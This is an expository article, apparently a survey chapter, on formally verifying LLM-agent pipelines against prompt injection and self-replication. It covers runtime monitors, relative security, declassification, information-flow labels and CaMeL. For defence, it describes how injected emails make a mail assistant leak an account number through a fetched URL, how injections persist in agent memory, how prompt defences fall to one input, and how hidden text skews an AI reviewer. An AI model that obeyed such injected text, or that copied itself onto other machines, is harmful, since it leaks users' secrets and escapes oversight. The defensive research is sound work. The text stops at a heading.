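# Formal verification of LLM-agent pipelines against prompt injection and self-replication

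## Agent pipelines, prompt injection, self-replication and formal verification

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with a program that acts on its output. When the model outputs a request to, for example, search a mailbox, send a message or edit a file, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop for a user who has stated a task in ordinary language. An agent pipeline consists of the model and the program, tools, memory and permissions through which it acts.

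An agent pipeline reads text written by strangers, who can use that text to steer it. One response is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. For an agent pipeline, the aim is a guarantee such as "no email, whatever its wording, can make this agent send the account number to an outsider". The proofs cover the program around the model, not the model itself.

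### One turn of an agent

Alice has a mail assistant with five tools, which let it read her inbox, look up her account number, fetch a web page, send email, and write to a notes file. The program loads the notes file into the model's input at the start of every session so that the assistant remembers what Alice likes. One email in the inbox comes from an attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a smaller version of this example, in which an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email, and summarises it for her.

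Suppose Alice types "summarise my latest email". The program assembles the model's context (all the text it receives as input) from a description of the tools, the notes file and Alice's request. The model outputs text, and Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, explains how that text becomes an action. The developer tells the model to write tool requests in a special syntax, and ordinary code scans the output for that syntax, extracts the arguments, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. Here the model outputs a request to read the inbox. The program fetches the email, appends it to the context and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a summary, which the program shows to Alice. The model never accesses the inbox directly. Its output affects the world only through ordinary code, and it is possible to prove theorems about that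 code.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and represents the exchange as an alternating list of prompts and responses, p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, … The program draws each response from a probability distribution that depends on all the prompts and responses before it, joined into one string. The second response in Alice's session therefore depends on p₁ + r₁ + p₂, where p₁ contains her request and p₂ contains the attacker's email. The plus sign joins the strings without recording who wrote which part.

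Developers do add such a record, using delimiters and role labels to mark a passage as a document or as a user's message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. Databases can have a hard boundary because parameterised queries send commands and data to the database engine separately, so it can never interpret a customer's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that an LLM has no equivalent separation. It only predicts the next token in a sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). He concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

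### Prompt injection and the two senses of self-replication

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the operator may have written, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message. Prompt injection is untrusted content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Some papers use the term more widely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also counts attacks that the user types in. In Alice's inbox, the attacker's email contains an instruction for the assistant to fetch a web address that includes her account number. If the model follows it, the attacker gets the number from the request itself, whatever page the server returns.

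That is a leak, but an injection can also hijack an agent without revealing anything, for instance by making it send a message that Alice never asked for. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) separates the two harms and shows that protecting against one does not protect against the other. For example, an assistant that replies to every email with its user's calendar can be tricked into sending an unrequested second reply that reveals nothing new.

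Filters and special training make such attacks succeed less often but don't rule them out. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Anyone defending Alice's assistant therefore has to plan for the model obeying the attacker.

A self-replicating prompt is an injected text that makes an agent store it or pass it on, so that it reaches other agents or later sessions. Willison warned in 2023 that a malicious prompt could make a model include the same attack, or a modified version, in its output, which would then reach the next model to read that output. Alice's assistant can spread such a prompt by emailing it to somebody else's assistant, or by writing it to the notes file and reading it again the next day. The notes file is a carrier, a stored object whose text may later enter a model's context.

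The second way has a precedent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. Injected instructions entered the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The instructions persisted across sessions but did not spread to other users, which would have required a channel to them.

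In program self-replication, an agent starts a working copy of itself, with its code and its access to a model, on other computing resources, and this can happen without an attacker. Alice's assistant, as described, has no obvious way to do this because it has no tool for running code or renting a server, but many coding agents can do both. Unlike a self-replicating prompt, which spreads through agents that other people are already running, a self-replicating program has to find a machine, credentials and a model to call, and a proof about the contents of a notes file does not prevent that.

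### What it means to verify a program

Verification checks a system against a specification, a precise statement of how the system must behave. Many useful specifications are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One example is the rule that the assistant never fetches a web page after reading an email. If the assistant breaks this rule, the log up to the violation is enough to prove it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request from Alice eventually gets an answer. No finite log can refute this property, since the answer might still come.

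Safety alone is easy to achieve, since an assistant that refuses every request leaks nothing. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially passes his security test, so one must separately check whether the agent still completes its tasks. Some security requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties because they compare runs with each other. The classic example is noninterference, which requires that an observer's view not depend on the protected inputs. A recent example is relative security, which compares an agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted content.

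A proof assistant is a program such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq in which a person writes definitions, a theorem and an argument, and which accepts the argument only if every step follows. It can handle arguments about infinitely many possible emails, but writing them takes a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, needed about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly nineteen for each line of code, and that one later feature required about a person-year of re-verification. Donaldson also reports that the best language models of late 2025 were much better at writing such proofs than earlier models. The proof assistant checks what the models write, so nobody has to trust them, but a person still has to make sure that the theorem is the one Alice needs.

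A model checker works with less human help. ("Model" here means a simplified description of the system, not a language model.) The user supplies the description and a property, and the checker explores every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that lead to the failure. A description of Alice's assistant might record which tools it holds, whether it has read untrusted content and whether the notes file contains any. Given the property "text from the attacker's email never enters a later session", the checker would return four steps: read the email, write to the notes, end the session, load the notes. The method's weakness is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as the description includes more facts. Ten independent yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and forty give more than a trillion. A network of agents has many more than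 forty such facts.

The runtime monitor is trusted code that checks every tool call before it takes effect and allows or denies it. In Dongol's formal version, a monitor consists of a starting state, a function that decides each request, and a function that updates the state as the agent acts. For Alice, the state could be the set of tools the assistant may currently use. When the assistant reads an email, the update function removes web fetching from the set, and the decision function then denies the attacker's request. A rule like this, which withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted content or is about to, is called a fence.

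A monitor can enforce safety properties because it can block a bad call before it happens, but it cannot make the assistant finish a task. Its guarantees must be proved separately, which a proof assistant or model checker can do because the monitor is small and deterministic. The guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that no relevant action can bypass the monitor, and on the trusted computing base, meaning all the code and configuration that must be correct for them to hold.

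### Why the proofs leave the network alone

Proving that the model never follows the attacker's email would be simpler. Researchers do verify neural networks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly competition for their tools. Most of this research has dealt with one narrow property, local robustness, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a verification toolkit. A network is locally robust if a small change to an input does not change its answer.

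The most obvious obstacle is the size of the models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden flaws in networks, puts the limit for certifying that a network has no backdoors at roughly ten million parameters. Beyond that, the tools run out of time or return bounds too loose to be useful. The limit may have risen since mid-2025, but large language models have billions of parameters, so a modest rise would not be enough to certify them.

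The number of possible inputs also makes verification difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that this number grows exponentially with input length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must try every input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of twenty tokens. The way around this is to restrict the inputs to a set with a regular structure, but emails from strangers have no such structure.

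The other obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the theorem down. It seems the harder of the two, because faster tools and more computing power would not remove it. "Do not obey bad instructions" has no formal definition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data among its open research questions. A rule that the model should follow nothing in a passage marked as data would be too strict, because an agent that reads a software manual is supposed to follow the instructions in it. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" also depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express.

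The proofs therefore treat the model as an operating system treats a program of unknown origin. They do not assume that it behaves well, and they verify the code that mediates between it and the outside world. A model that refuses the attacker 99 times out of 100 does not change the argument much because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, the attacker can exploit the remaining case. In the idealised version, the model is an arbitrary function from text to text and the theorem holds for every such function, so it would still hold if a newer model replaced the current one.

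The actual theorems limit what "every" covers. Dongol lets the attacker choose which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it, but this schedule is fixed in advance, and in the main theorem each obeyed instruction produces a single tool call. The proof does not cover a model in which the timing of obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's last answer. Garby and colleagues run their agents on an interpreter that is verified in Lean and takes the model as a parameter, and their main theorem also covers agents that write and execute new code. Their guarantee concerns how information flows through the program and does not establish whether Alice's summary is accurate.

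### Plan-then-execute and dual-LLM designs

If the model can call any tool at any time, every call it makes after reading an attacker's email is suspect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose designs that give up some generality to prevent untrusted input from triggering consequential actions once it enters an agent. Two of these designs recur throughout the work on verification.

A plan-then-execute agent fixes its sequence of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any untrusted content. For "summarise my latest email", the plan is to read the inbox, summarise the email and show the result. Fetching a web page is not in the plan, so the attacker's email cannot add it. The email can still corrupt the content of planned steps. If Alice had asked the assistant to send the summary to her accountant, the attacker could not have changed the recipient but could have rewritten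 the message. The protection also depends on enforcing the plan. In Dongol's model of this design, the LLM can insert an extra call between two planned steps, and only the monitor stops it.

Willison's dual-LLM pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. When a user requests a summary of their latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model, which has received only the two names, tells the controller to display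 $VAR2. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when it can check that output completely, for example when the output must be one of a few fixed categories.

The attacker can still control what the quarantined model answers. If Alice wants to reply to an address that appears in the body of an email, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will put it into the outgoing message without either model detecting the problem. CaMeL, a 2025 system, refines the pattern by tracking where each value came from. Willison himself called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. Alice's notes file makes that mistake easy. If the controller saves $VAR2 there as a reminder and loads the file into the privileged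 model's context the next morning, the attacker's text reaches the model that can use the tools.

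## Writing down the pipeline, the attacker and the property to prove

To verify her mail assistant, Alice needs a description precise enough to prove theorems about. It must cover what the assistant does at each step, what the attacker can write and see, and which outcomes count as harm. Dongol's PlanTERS framework provides such descriptions for plan-then-execute agents.

### The assistant as a state machine

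In PlanTERS a plan is a finite list of commands. A command can read a trusted value, read untrusted content, call a tool, compute on the agent's memory, jump to another line of the plan, or start a fresh session of the model. If Alice's assistant looks up her account number before summarising an email, its plan has three lines:

1. Read the account number from a trusted source and store it as *secret*.
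2. Read an email from the inbox, an untrusted source, and store it as *mail*.
3. Compute *summary* from *mail*.

The plan treats the language model's summarizing step as an ordinary function that takes an email and returns a summary. The model gets separate treatment only where it departs from the plan.

The agent's state is a tuple ⟨pc, mem, T, U, C, o, π⟩. Here pc is the current line of the plan, and mem holds the stored variables. T and U hold the trusted and untrusted inputs that the agent has not yet read. C is the model's context, which here means only the untrusted content read in the current session. The entry o determines when the model obeys an instruction in that context, and π is a request awaiting the monitor's decision. The monitor has its own state.

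At each step the agent executes the next line of the plan, unless the model obeys something in C. If it does, the agent makes the injected call and stays on the same line, so the injection delays the plan without cancelling it. In the attack on Alice, the first step stores her account number, and the second stores the email and adds it to C. At the third step the model obeys the email, and the agent requests a web page whose address contains the account number. If the monitor still permits fetching, the attacker's server receives the number. The assistant then writes the summary as planned, and Alice sees nothing unusual.

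In this description, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and the text of a fetched page arrives through a separate untrusted read. Dongol therefore excludes tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

The trusted parts are the plan, the interpreter that runs it, the monitor and Alice's own inputs. Whoever builds the formal model has to sort the data sources into T and U. If a source is in the wrong group, the proof still goes through but is worthless. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders belongs in U. So does the notes file, if the assistant can write to it after reading mail. Dongol also assumes that untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read, and that a fresh session clears everything the language model retains from earlier content. The second assumption fails for any assistant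 that keeps memories between sessions.

### The attacker on three axes

The attacker writes U's contents. Dongol describes the attacker's other powers by what the attacker can observe, how much control it has over the model, and what an instruction can do if the model obeys it.

On the observation axis, an event-level attacker sees the calls that reach it, with their arguments and in order. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. Suppose Alice must approve the exact text of every reply, and an injected call would send her private data instead. The monitor blocks that call unless the data equals the approved reply. An event-level attacker receives the same single message either way, but the message leaves one step earlier when the two texts are equal, so a step-level attacker learns that they match. A third kind of attacker also sees refused requests, perhaps through an error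 message, and can learn from a refusal which permissions Alice has granted.

The event level compares two runs only if the same number of calls reach the attacker between consecutive reads. It therefore misses an injection that sends a message when a secret bit is 0 and nothing when it is 1, although any real recipient could tell the difference. The step level catches some of these cases but misses others, because it compares only runs of equal length.

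The second axis is the attacker's control of the model. The attacker decides what the model obeys by choosing a parser, which maps a piece of text to the tool call that the model extracts from it. The call's arguments may depend on everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. This strong assumption defeats some popular defences. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. Dongol represents the marking as a reversible function, so the attacker can choose a parser that reverses it. Spotlighting may still help with a real model, but proving that it does would require an assumption about that model.

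The third axis is what an obeyed instruction can do. In Dongol's main theorem it can make a single tool call, but in a stronger version it can run a whole program, which can do harm without calling any tool. For example, suppose an assistant reads a secret, reads an email and echoes the email back to its sender. An injected program can overwrite the variable *mail* with the secret, so that the assistant's own planned reply leaks it. A monitor that blocks every injected call would not prevent this leak. In the dual-LLM version, the injection can only corrupt an answer from the quarantined model, but the attacker can choose any answer.

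The plan and the deployment determine an agent's position on the first and third axes, and the attacker chooses its position on the second. An agent can be secure at one point on these axes and leak at another, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the point.

### A rule about single actions

Suppose Alice adds a payment tool. She might require that the assistant never pay a recipient taken from untrusted content. Call a value tainted if it derives from such content. The rule is then a safety property:

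for every run τ and every step i: τ(i) = Pay(r, amount) ⟹ r is not tainted.

A monitor that tracks which values are tainted can enforce this rule, but the rule is too strict for a common task. If Alice asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, the payee has to come from the email, so the rule blocks honest invoices as well as fraudulent ones. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' persistent memory, relaxes a similar rule by letting the user authorise the exact value. Alice would see the payee's name and confirm it. This confirmation is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, and it protects her only if she reads the name.

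The rule also misses some leaks. A payment to an approved recipient could carry Alice's account number in its reference field. She could add rules for that field and other channels, but some leaks don't show up in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why she is busy. The assistant offers one free time if a confidential interview fills a slot, and a different one if an ordinary meeting does. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them reveals which kind of meeting fills the slot.

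### Noninterference, with and without exceptions

To express such a leak, the property has to compare runs. For a run τ, let Sec(τ) be the user's secrets, Act(τ) the content that the attacker wrote, and Obs(τ) what the attacker observed. Noninterference is the requirement

for all runs τ₁, τ₂: Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) ⟹ Obs(τ₁) = Obs(τ₂).

The secrets may differ between the two runs, but the attacker must not notice. Alice's unprotected assistant fails because, when it gets the same malicious email with two different account numbers, it fetches two different addresses. It passes if the monitor removes web fetching before the email can take effect and the attacker can't observe any other tool. This formula does not account for the randomness of language models, but Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic version for agent programs.

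Noninterference also rules out agents that do what their users want. In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Two runs with the same genuine request but different calendars produce different replies, so noninterference fails even though there was no attack.

The classical remedy is declassification, the deliberate release of chosen secrets. A function D picks out what the agent may reveal, and the requirement applies only to runs that agree on it:

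for all runs τ₁, τ₂: Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and D(Sec(τ₁)) = D(Sec(τ₂)) ⟹ Obs(τ₁) = Obs(τ₂).

If D returns the calendar, Meeting Reply passes. Dongol's Reset Code example adds a second secret, a reset code that the assistant holds from another task. The attacker injects an instruction to include the code in the reply. Two runs with the same calendar but different codes then produce different replies, so the agent fails, as it should.

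However, someone has to write D, and Pandey and colleagues' version of the property also needs a second function to select the parts of a message that matter. They concede that specifying both for realistic workflows can take substantial human judgment. Dongol objects that each task needs a new release policy, and that such a policy describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

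Enforcement is harder too. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of their property, because the property constrains pairs of runs and no single run can violate it. They also tested nine language models on a violating pair of runs. The models approved almost everything when they screened one action at a time, but flagged the problem when given both runs together.

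A proof is still possible despite this result, because it can quantify over all pairs of runs before the agent starts. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message once the agent has read the reasons in a calendar, but it will raise false alarms that leave Alice with blocked replies.

### Relative security

Relative security needs no release policy. The idea comes from processor design. Processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need and executing them early, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this prediction to extract secrets. *Relative security* (Dongol, Griffin and Popescu, 2024) introduced a way to separate the leaks that such an optimisation adds from those a program already has.

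For agents, let O be the LLM agent under its monitor. Let V be the reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor with a model that never obeys untrusted content. V still reads that content as data. O is relatively secure if every leak of O is also a leak of V:

for all runs τ₁, τ₂ of O with Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂), there are runs ρ₁, ρ₂ of V with Sec(ρ₁) = Sec(τ₁), Sec(ρ₂) = Sec(τ₂), Act(ρ₁) = Act(ρ₂) and Obs(ρ₁) ≠ Obs(ρ₂).

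Each reference run must also start with the same memory as the run it matches. Both reference runs must receive the same attacker input, which can differ from the one used against O.

Because of this freedom, Meeting Reply satisfies relative security. Suppose the attacker sends an email that does not request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. V would ignore that email, but it would send the same calendar in response to a genuine request. Reset Code violates relative security because no email makes V reveal the code. Alice's unprotected summariser also violates it, because V never fetches a web page. The result for Meeting Reply covers only the one injection that Dongol models. If the assistant holds another secret, a different injection may leak it.

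The two approaches can also be combined. Dongol proves that if V reveals no more than a policy allows, and O is relatively secure, then O also stays within that policy. Alice can therefore check a release policy on the reference agent, where she doesn't need to consider injections, and apply the result to the real agent.

Dongol points out a gap in relative security. Suppose an assistant reads a guess from the attacker and replies only whether it matches Alice's four-digit code. An injection makes it send the code instead. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could also have told any two codes apart using the reference V, given the right guess. But a reply without the injection tests only one of the 10,000 possible codes, while the injected reply reveals the correct one. A stronger version, uniform relative security, closes this gap by requiring that V's input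 depend only on the attacker's original input, not on the secrets.

### What if Alice never authorised the action?

Alice authorised her assistant to answer meeting requests. In the accepted attack on Meeting Reply, the assistant sends her calendar to someone who never requested a meeting. It seems odd for a security property to allow this, and Dongol grants that the action violates the task's authorisation. The defence is that the attacker gained nothing from the injection, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If Alice doesn't want strangers to have her calendar, the fault lies in the plan, which sends it to anyone who asks for a meeting, and she should change it.

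As an answer about information this is convincing. As an answer about actions it isn't, since relative security also accepts hijacks that reveal nothing new, such as the unrequested second calendar reply. Dongol's follow-up paper therefore defines relative integrity. Let In(τ) list the trusted inputs of a run, and let Log(τ) list those inputs together with the run's effects, such as payments and messages, in the order in which they occur. The requirement is

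for all runs τ₁, τ₂ of O with In(τ₁) = In(τ₂) and Log(τ₁) ≠ Log(τ₂), there are runs ρ₁, ρ₂ of V with Log(ρ₁) = Log(τ₁) and Log(ρ₂) = Log(τ₂).

As before, the reference runs start with matching memory and may read different untrusted content. The order matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after Alice has cancelled it.

In the earlier example, the request is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory as well, following it violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes V pay twice. Following an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also violates it. But following an instruction to change the payee to Mallory does not, since V would make the same payment if the invoice had named Mallory in the first place.

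That last verdict is reasonable when the attacker writes the whole invoice, but much less reasonable when Bob's invoice is genuine and Mallory has only added a comment to it. The definition cannot distinguish the two cases if the model treats the email as a single untrusted item, so the builder would have to represent the payee field and the comment as separate sources. The stricter rule against tainted recipients catches both cases. Anyone mainly worried about money going to the wrong person should prove that rule, or restrict payments to a list of known billers, even if relative integrity already holds.

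An agent can also pass both relative tests and still be seriously flawed. Dongol describes a support desk where a language model checks whether an email contains the customer's credential before the desk sends out order details. An attacker's email merely claims that the check has succeeded, and the model accepts it. Relative security holds because V already confirms or refuses guesses, and relative integrity holds because an honest customer gets the same reply. Yet the attacker can use the same email to get any customer's order details. The desk fails Dongol's third property, relative robustness, which requires that, for each leak, the same pair of reference runs reproduce both the leak and the effects. Having the model extract the credential and ordinary code compare it fixes the flaw.

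This weakness occurs in prompts written for Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts that contain a secret access code. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each of 43 such defences and replayed the models' recorded answers from the game. The same short input opened all 43. Dongol had selected these defences because they fail in this way, so the result does not show how often the input would succeed against other defences.

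### Definitions for agents without a fixed plan

Relative security requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. Many agents have no such plan, because the model chooses each call as it goes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that also apply to these agents. Under these definitions, whether an action is secure depends on its context, which includes the user's prompt, the history so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the list of authenticated sources and a graph of permitted information flows.

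An action is secure if it meets four conditions. The agent must be pursuing a permitted objective (task alignment), and the individual action must serve that objective (action alignment). The instructions behind it must come from an authenticated source (source authorization), and any data it sends must follow the permission graph (data isolation). Write H(a) = 1 if action a serves the user's objective and H(a) = 0 if it does not. Indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives through outside content, then has a compact definition:

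some instruction that caused a came from an unauthenticated source, and H(a) = 0.

Alice's case qualifies because fetching the attacker's address does not help to summarise an email. An oven temperature in a recipe that the user asked the agent to follow does not qualify. The injected calendar reply probably would, since sending Alice's calendar to someone who never asked to meet does not serve her purpose. In that case, these definitions match her intentions more closely than relative security does.

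These properties are hard to compute. Siu and colleagues rely on five "oracle functions", idealised procedures that, for example, identify which inputs caused an action or decide whether the action serves the objective. They describe identifying the causes as an open problem in interpretability, and they expect real systems to use another language model to approximate the decision about the objective. A guarantee that depends on that model can fail when the model is wrong. Dongol's definition doesn't require knowing which text caused a call, because it compares only the behaviour of two agents.

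Another problem is that the source condition in the combined formula can never fail by itself. The formula requires H(a) = 1 of every secure action, but it accepts an unauthenticated source whenever H(a) = 1. In one of the paper's own examples, a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but their formula accepts it unless the permission graph forbids the flow. They do not claim that the four properties are complete, and this case suggests that the source condition needs revision.

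None of these definitions deals well with an attacker who corrupts a judgment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a submitted paper. Suppose hidden text in the paper raises its score. The agent makes no extra call and reveals no secret, and a reference agent would give the same score to a better paper, so the attack violates none of the relative properties. Judgment integrity requires that the decision stay the same under every change to the paper that is irrelevant to the task. Proving this would require defining "irrelevant" and proving something about the model itself.

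### Matching the property to the worry

These comparisons all leave out two of Alice's possible worries. The first is that the assistant fails to do its job. To rule this out, Alice needs a liveness property, such as "the assistant eventually sends every reply that I approve". Dongol's approval examples show that whether such a property holds can depend on a small design choice. If Alice approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can use up her approval, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact text, every approved reply eventually goes out, provided the model does not obey injections forever.

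The other worry is replication. PlanTERS excludes multi-agent systems, and Siu and colleagues do not specify what must hold when one agent delegates to another. Dongol models the ChatGPT memory flaw by treating each load from memory as an untrusted read. But the memory contents in that model come from a fixed list of inputs, so they do not depend on what the agent wrote earlier. A proof can therefore show that loading a stored instruction does no harm, whatever the memory contains, but it cannot show that the agent never stored the instruction. Alice needs a safety property about writes to carriers to show that, and another about messages to other agents. Preventing program self-replication requires a separate rule about calls that start code or obtain machines.

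| Worry | Property to prove | Verdict or requirement for Alice's assistant | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Relative security, or noninterference with declassification if she can write the release policy | Both reject the fetch that carries her account number | Leaks through timing or message counts, depending on the observer; for relative security, also how much one message reveals |
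| Unauthorised action | A safety property on actions, together with relative integrity | The rule on recipients rejects a payment to Mallory taken from an email; relative integrity rejects an extra payment | Corrupted judgements and message text within planned actions |
| Task left undone | A liveness property | Every reply she approves eventually goes out | Whether the reply is any good |
| Replication | Safety properties on carrier writes, messages to other agents, and calls that start code or obtain machines | No text from an email reaches the notes file or another agent as trusted input | Channels that the model of the pipeline omits |

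## Labelling data and checking the labels at every tool call

A rule against paying a tainted recipient works only if the program keeps a record that the recipient came from an email, even after a language model has copied and reformatted it. In information-flow control, the program keeps this record by attaching a label to every value and computing a new label whenever it combines values, and it checks the labels before each tool call. Denning published the mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976, and several research groups have applied it to agents since 2024.

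### How labels combine

In the simplest scheme, a label has an integrity part, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality part, which is public (P) or secret (S). An order on the labels, written ⊑, defines where data may go. T ⊑ U means trusted data may flow to a place meant for untrusted data, and P ⊑ S means public data may flow to a place meant for secrets. The checks are meant to prevent the reverse flows.

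When the program combines two values, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Alice's account number has the label (T, S) and a stranger's public text has (U, P). A string containing both gets (T, S) ⊔ (U, P) = (U, S), because it depends on untrusted content and contains a secret. A set of labels with such an order and such joins is called a lattice. (Strictly it is a join-semilattice, since a full lattice needs a second operation that label tracking doesn't use.)

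Two values for each part of a label are often too few. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) also describes confidentiality labels that list the people who may read a value. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written part of a value, and the join is then the union of the lists.

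A language model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably trace which parts the model used. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method but leave it out of their system. It finds the messages that influence a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

The program checks the labels just before it runs a tool. The decision to call the tool has a label ℓ₀, and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The integrity rule permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the integrity part of ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is T. The confidentiality rule permits a call that sends out a value only if every recipient is on the value's list of permitted readers.

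### Alice's assistant, value by value

Suppose again that Alice's assistant looks up her account number, reads the attacker's email and summarises it, all in one conversation with one model.

| Value | Origin | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Alice | trusted | anyone |
| Account number | bank lookup | trusted | Alice |
| Latest email | inbox | untrusted | Alice and the sender |
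| Summary | model, with all of the above in its context | untrusted | Alice |
| Web address requested by the injection | model, with all of the above in its context | untrusted | Alice |

The summary and the web address get the same label because they come from the same context. The program can show Alice the summary because she is allowed to read it and a reply to the user has no outside effect. It refuses to fetch the web address under either rule, since the model requested the fetch after reading untrusted content and the server's owner is not allowed to read the account number.

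The two rules give different results if the assistant never looked up the account number. The context then contains only data the attacker is already allowed to read, so the confidentiality rule would let an injection trigger an unrequested message to the attacker, and only the integrity rule would stop it.

The labels in the first three rows depend on how a program first labels each source, and all later labels inherit any mistake. Costa and colleagues, for example, infer an email's readers from its sender and recipient addresses, although someone may have shared it more widely.

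This scheme is secure but blocks too much. If Alice asks the assistant to email the summary to her accountant, the integrity rule blocks the request because the model has already read an untrusted email. Nothing the model does after reading that email counts as trusted in that conversation.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account. It contains 97 tasks from users and 36 from attackers, with code that checks whether the agent completed each one. With GPT-4o, a plain agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20%. The rate hardly fell on the travel tasks, because many of their tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal no secrets.

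The dual-LLM pattern reduces this drawback by keeping untrusted content out of the planning model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists CaMeL and FIDES as systems that combine the pattern with labels.

### CaMeL and its restricted Python plans

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model writes a program from the user's request before it has seen any untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. The program is in a restricted form of Python that leaves out constructs such as arbitrary while loops. If Alice asks her assistant to acknowledge the latest email at whatever reply address it gives, the plan might be:

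```
mail = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Which address should replies go to?", mail)
send_email(address, "Received, thank you.")
```

CaMeL's interpreter executes these lines and calls the tools itself. It calls the quarantined model like any other function and stores the output in a variable. An injection in the email can't add a fourth line or change the text of the reply, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, as in the plain dual-LLM pattern.

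To catch this, the interpreter labels every value with the set of sources it came from and the set of readers who may see it. The variable *mail* has the inbox as a source, and *address* inherits that source because the quarantined model derived it from *mail*. The reply text comes only from the plan.

Before running a tool, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments, and the arguments' sources and readers to a policy. The policy is an ordinary Python function that returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. Alice's policy for sending email could deny any recipient whose sources include the inbox. Each policy checks one call at a time, so it can't require a later step to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker for such requirements.

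Since the plan is a program, CaMeL can handle tasks with branches and repeated steps, but its protection then depends on the interpreter labelling data correctly for every language feature. Garby and colleagues observe that CaMeL's labelling rules are defined only by the Python code that implements them. They found, for instance, that inserting an untrusted value into a string literal makes it trusted. CaMeL's own developers called formalisation important future work.

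### FIDES and its deliberate relaxations

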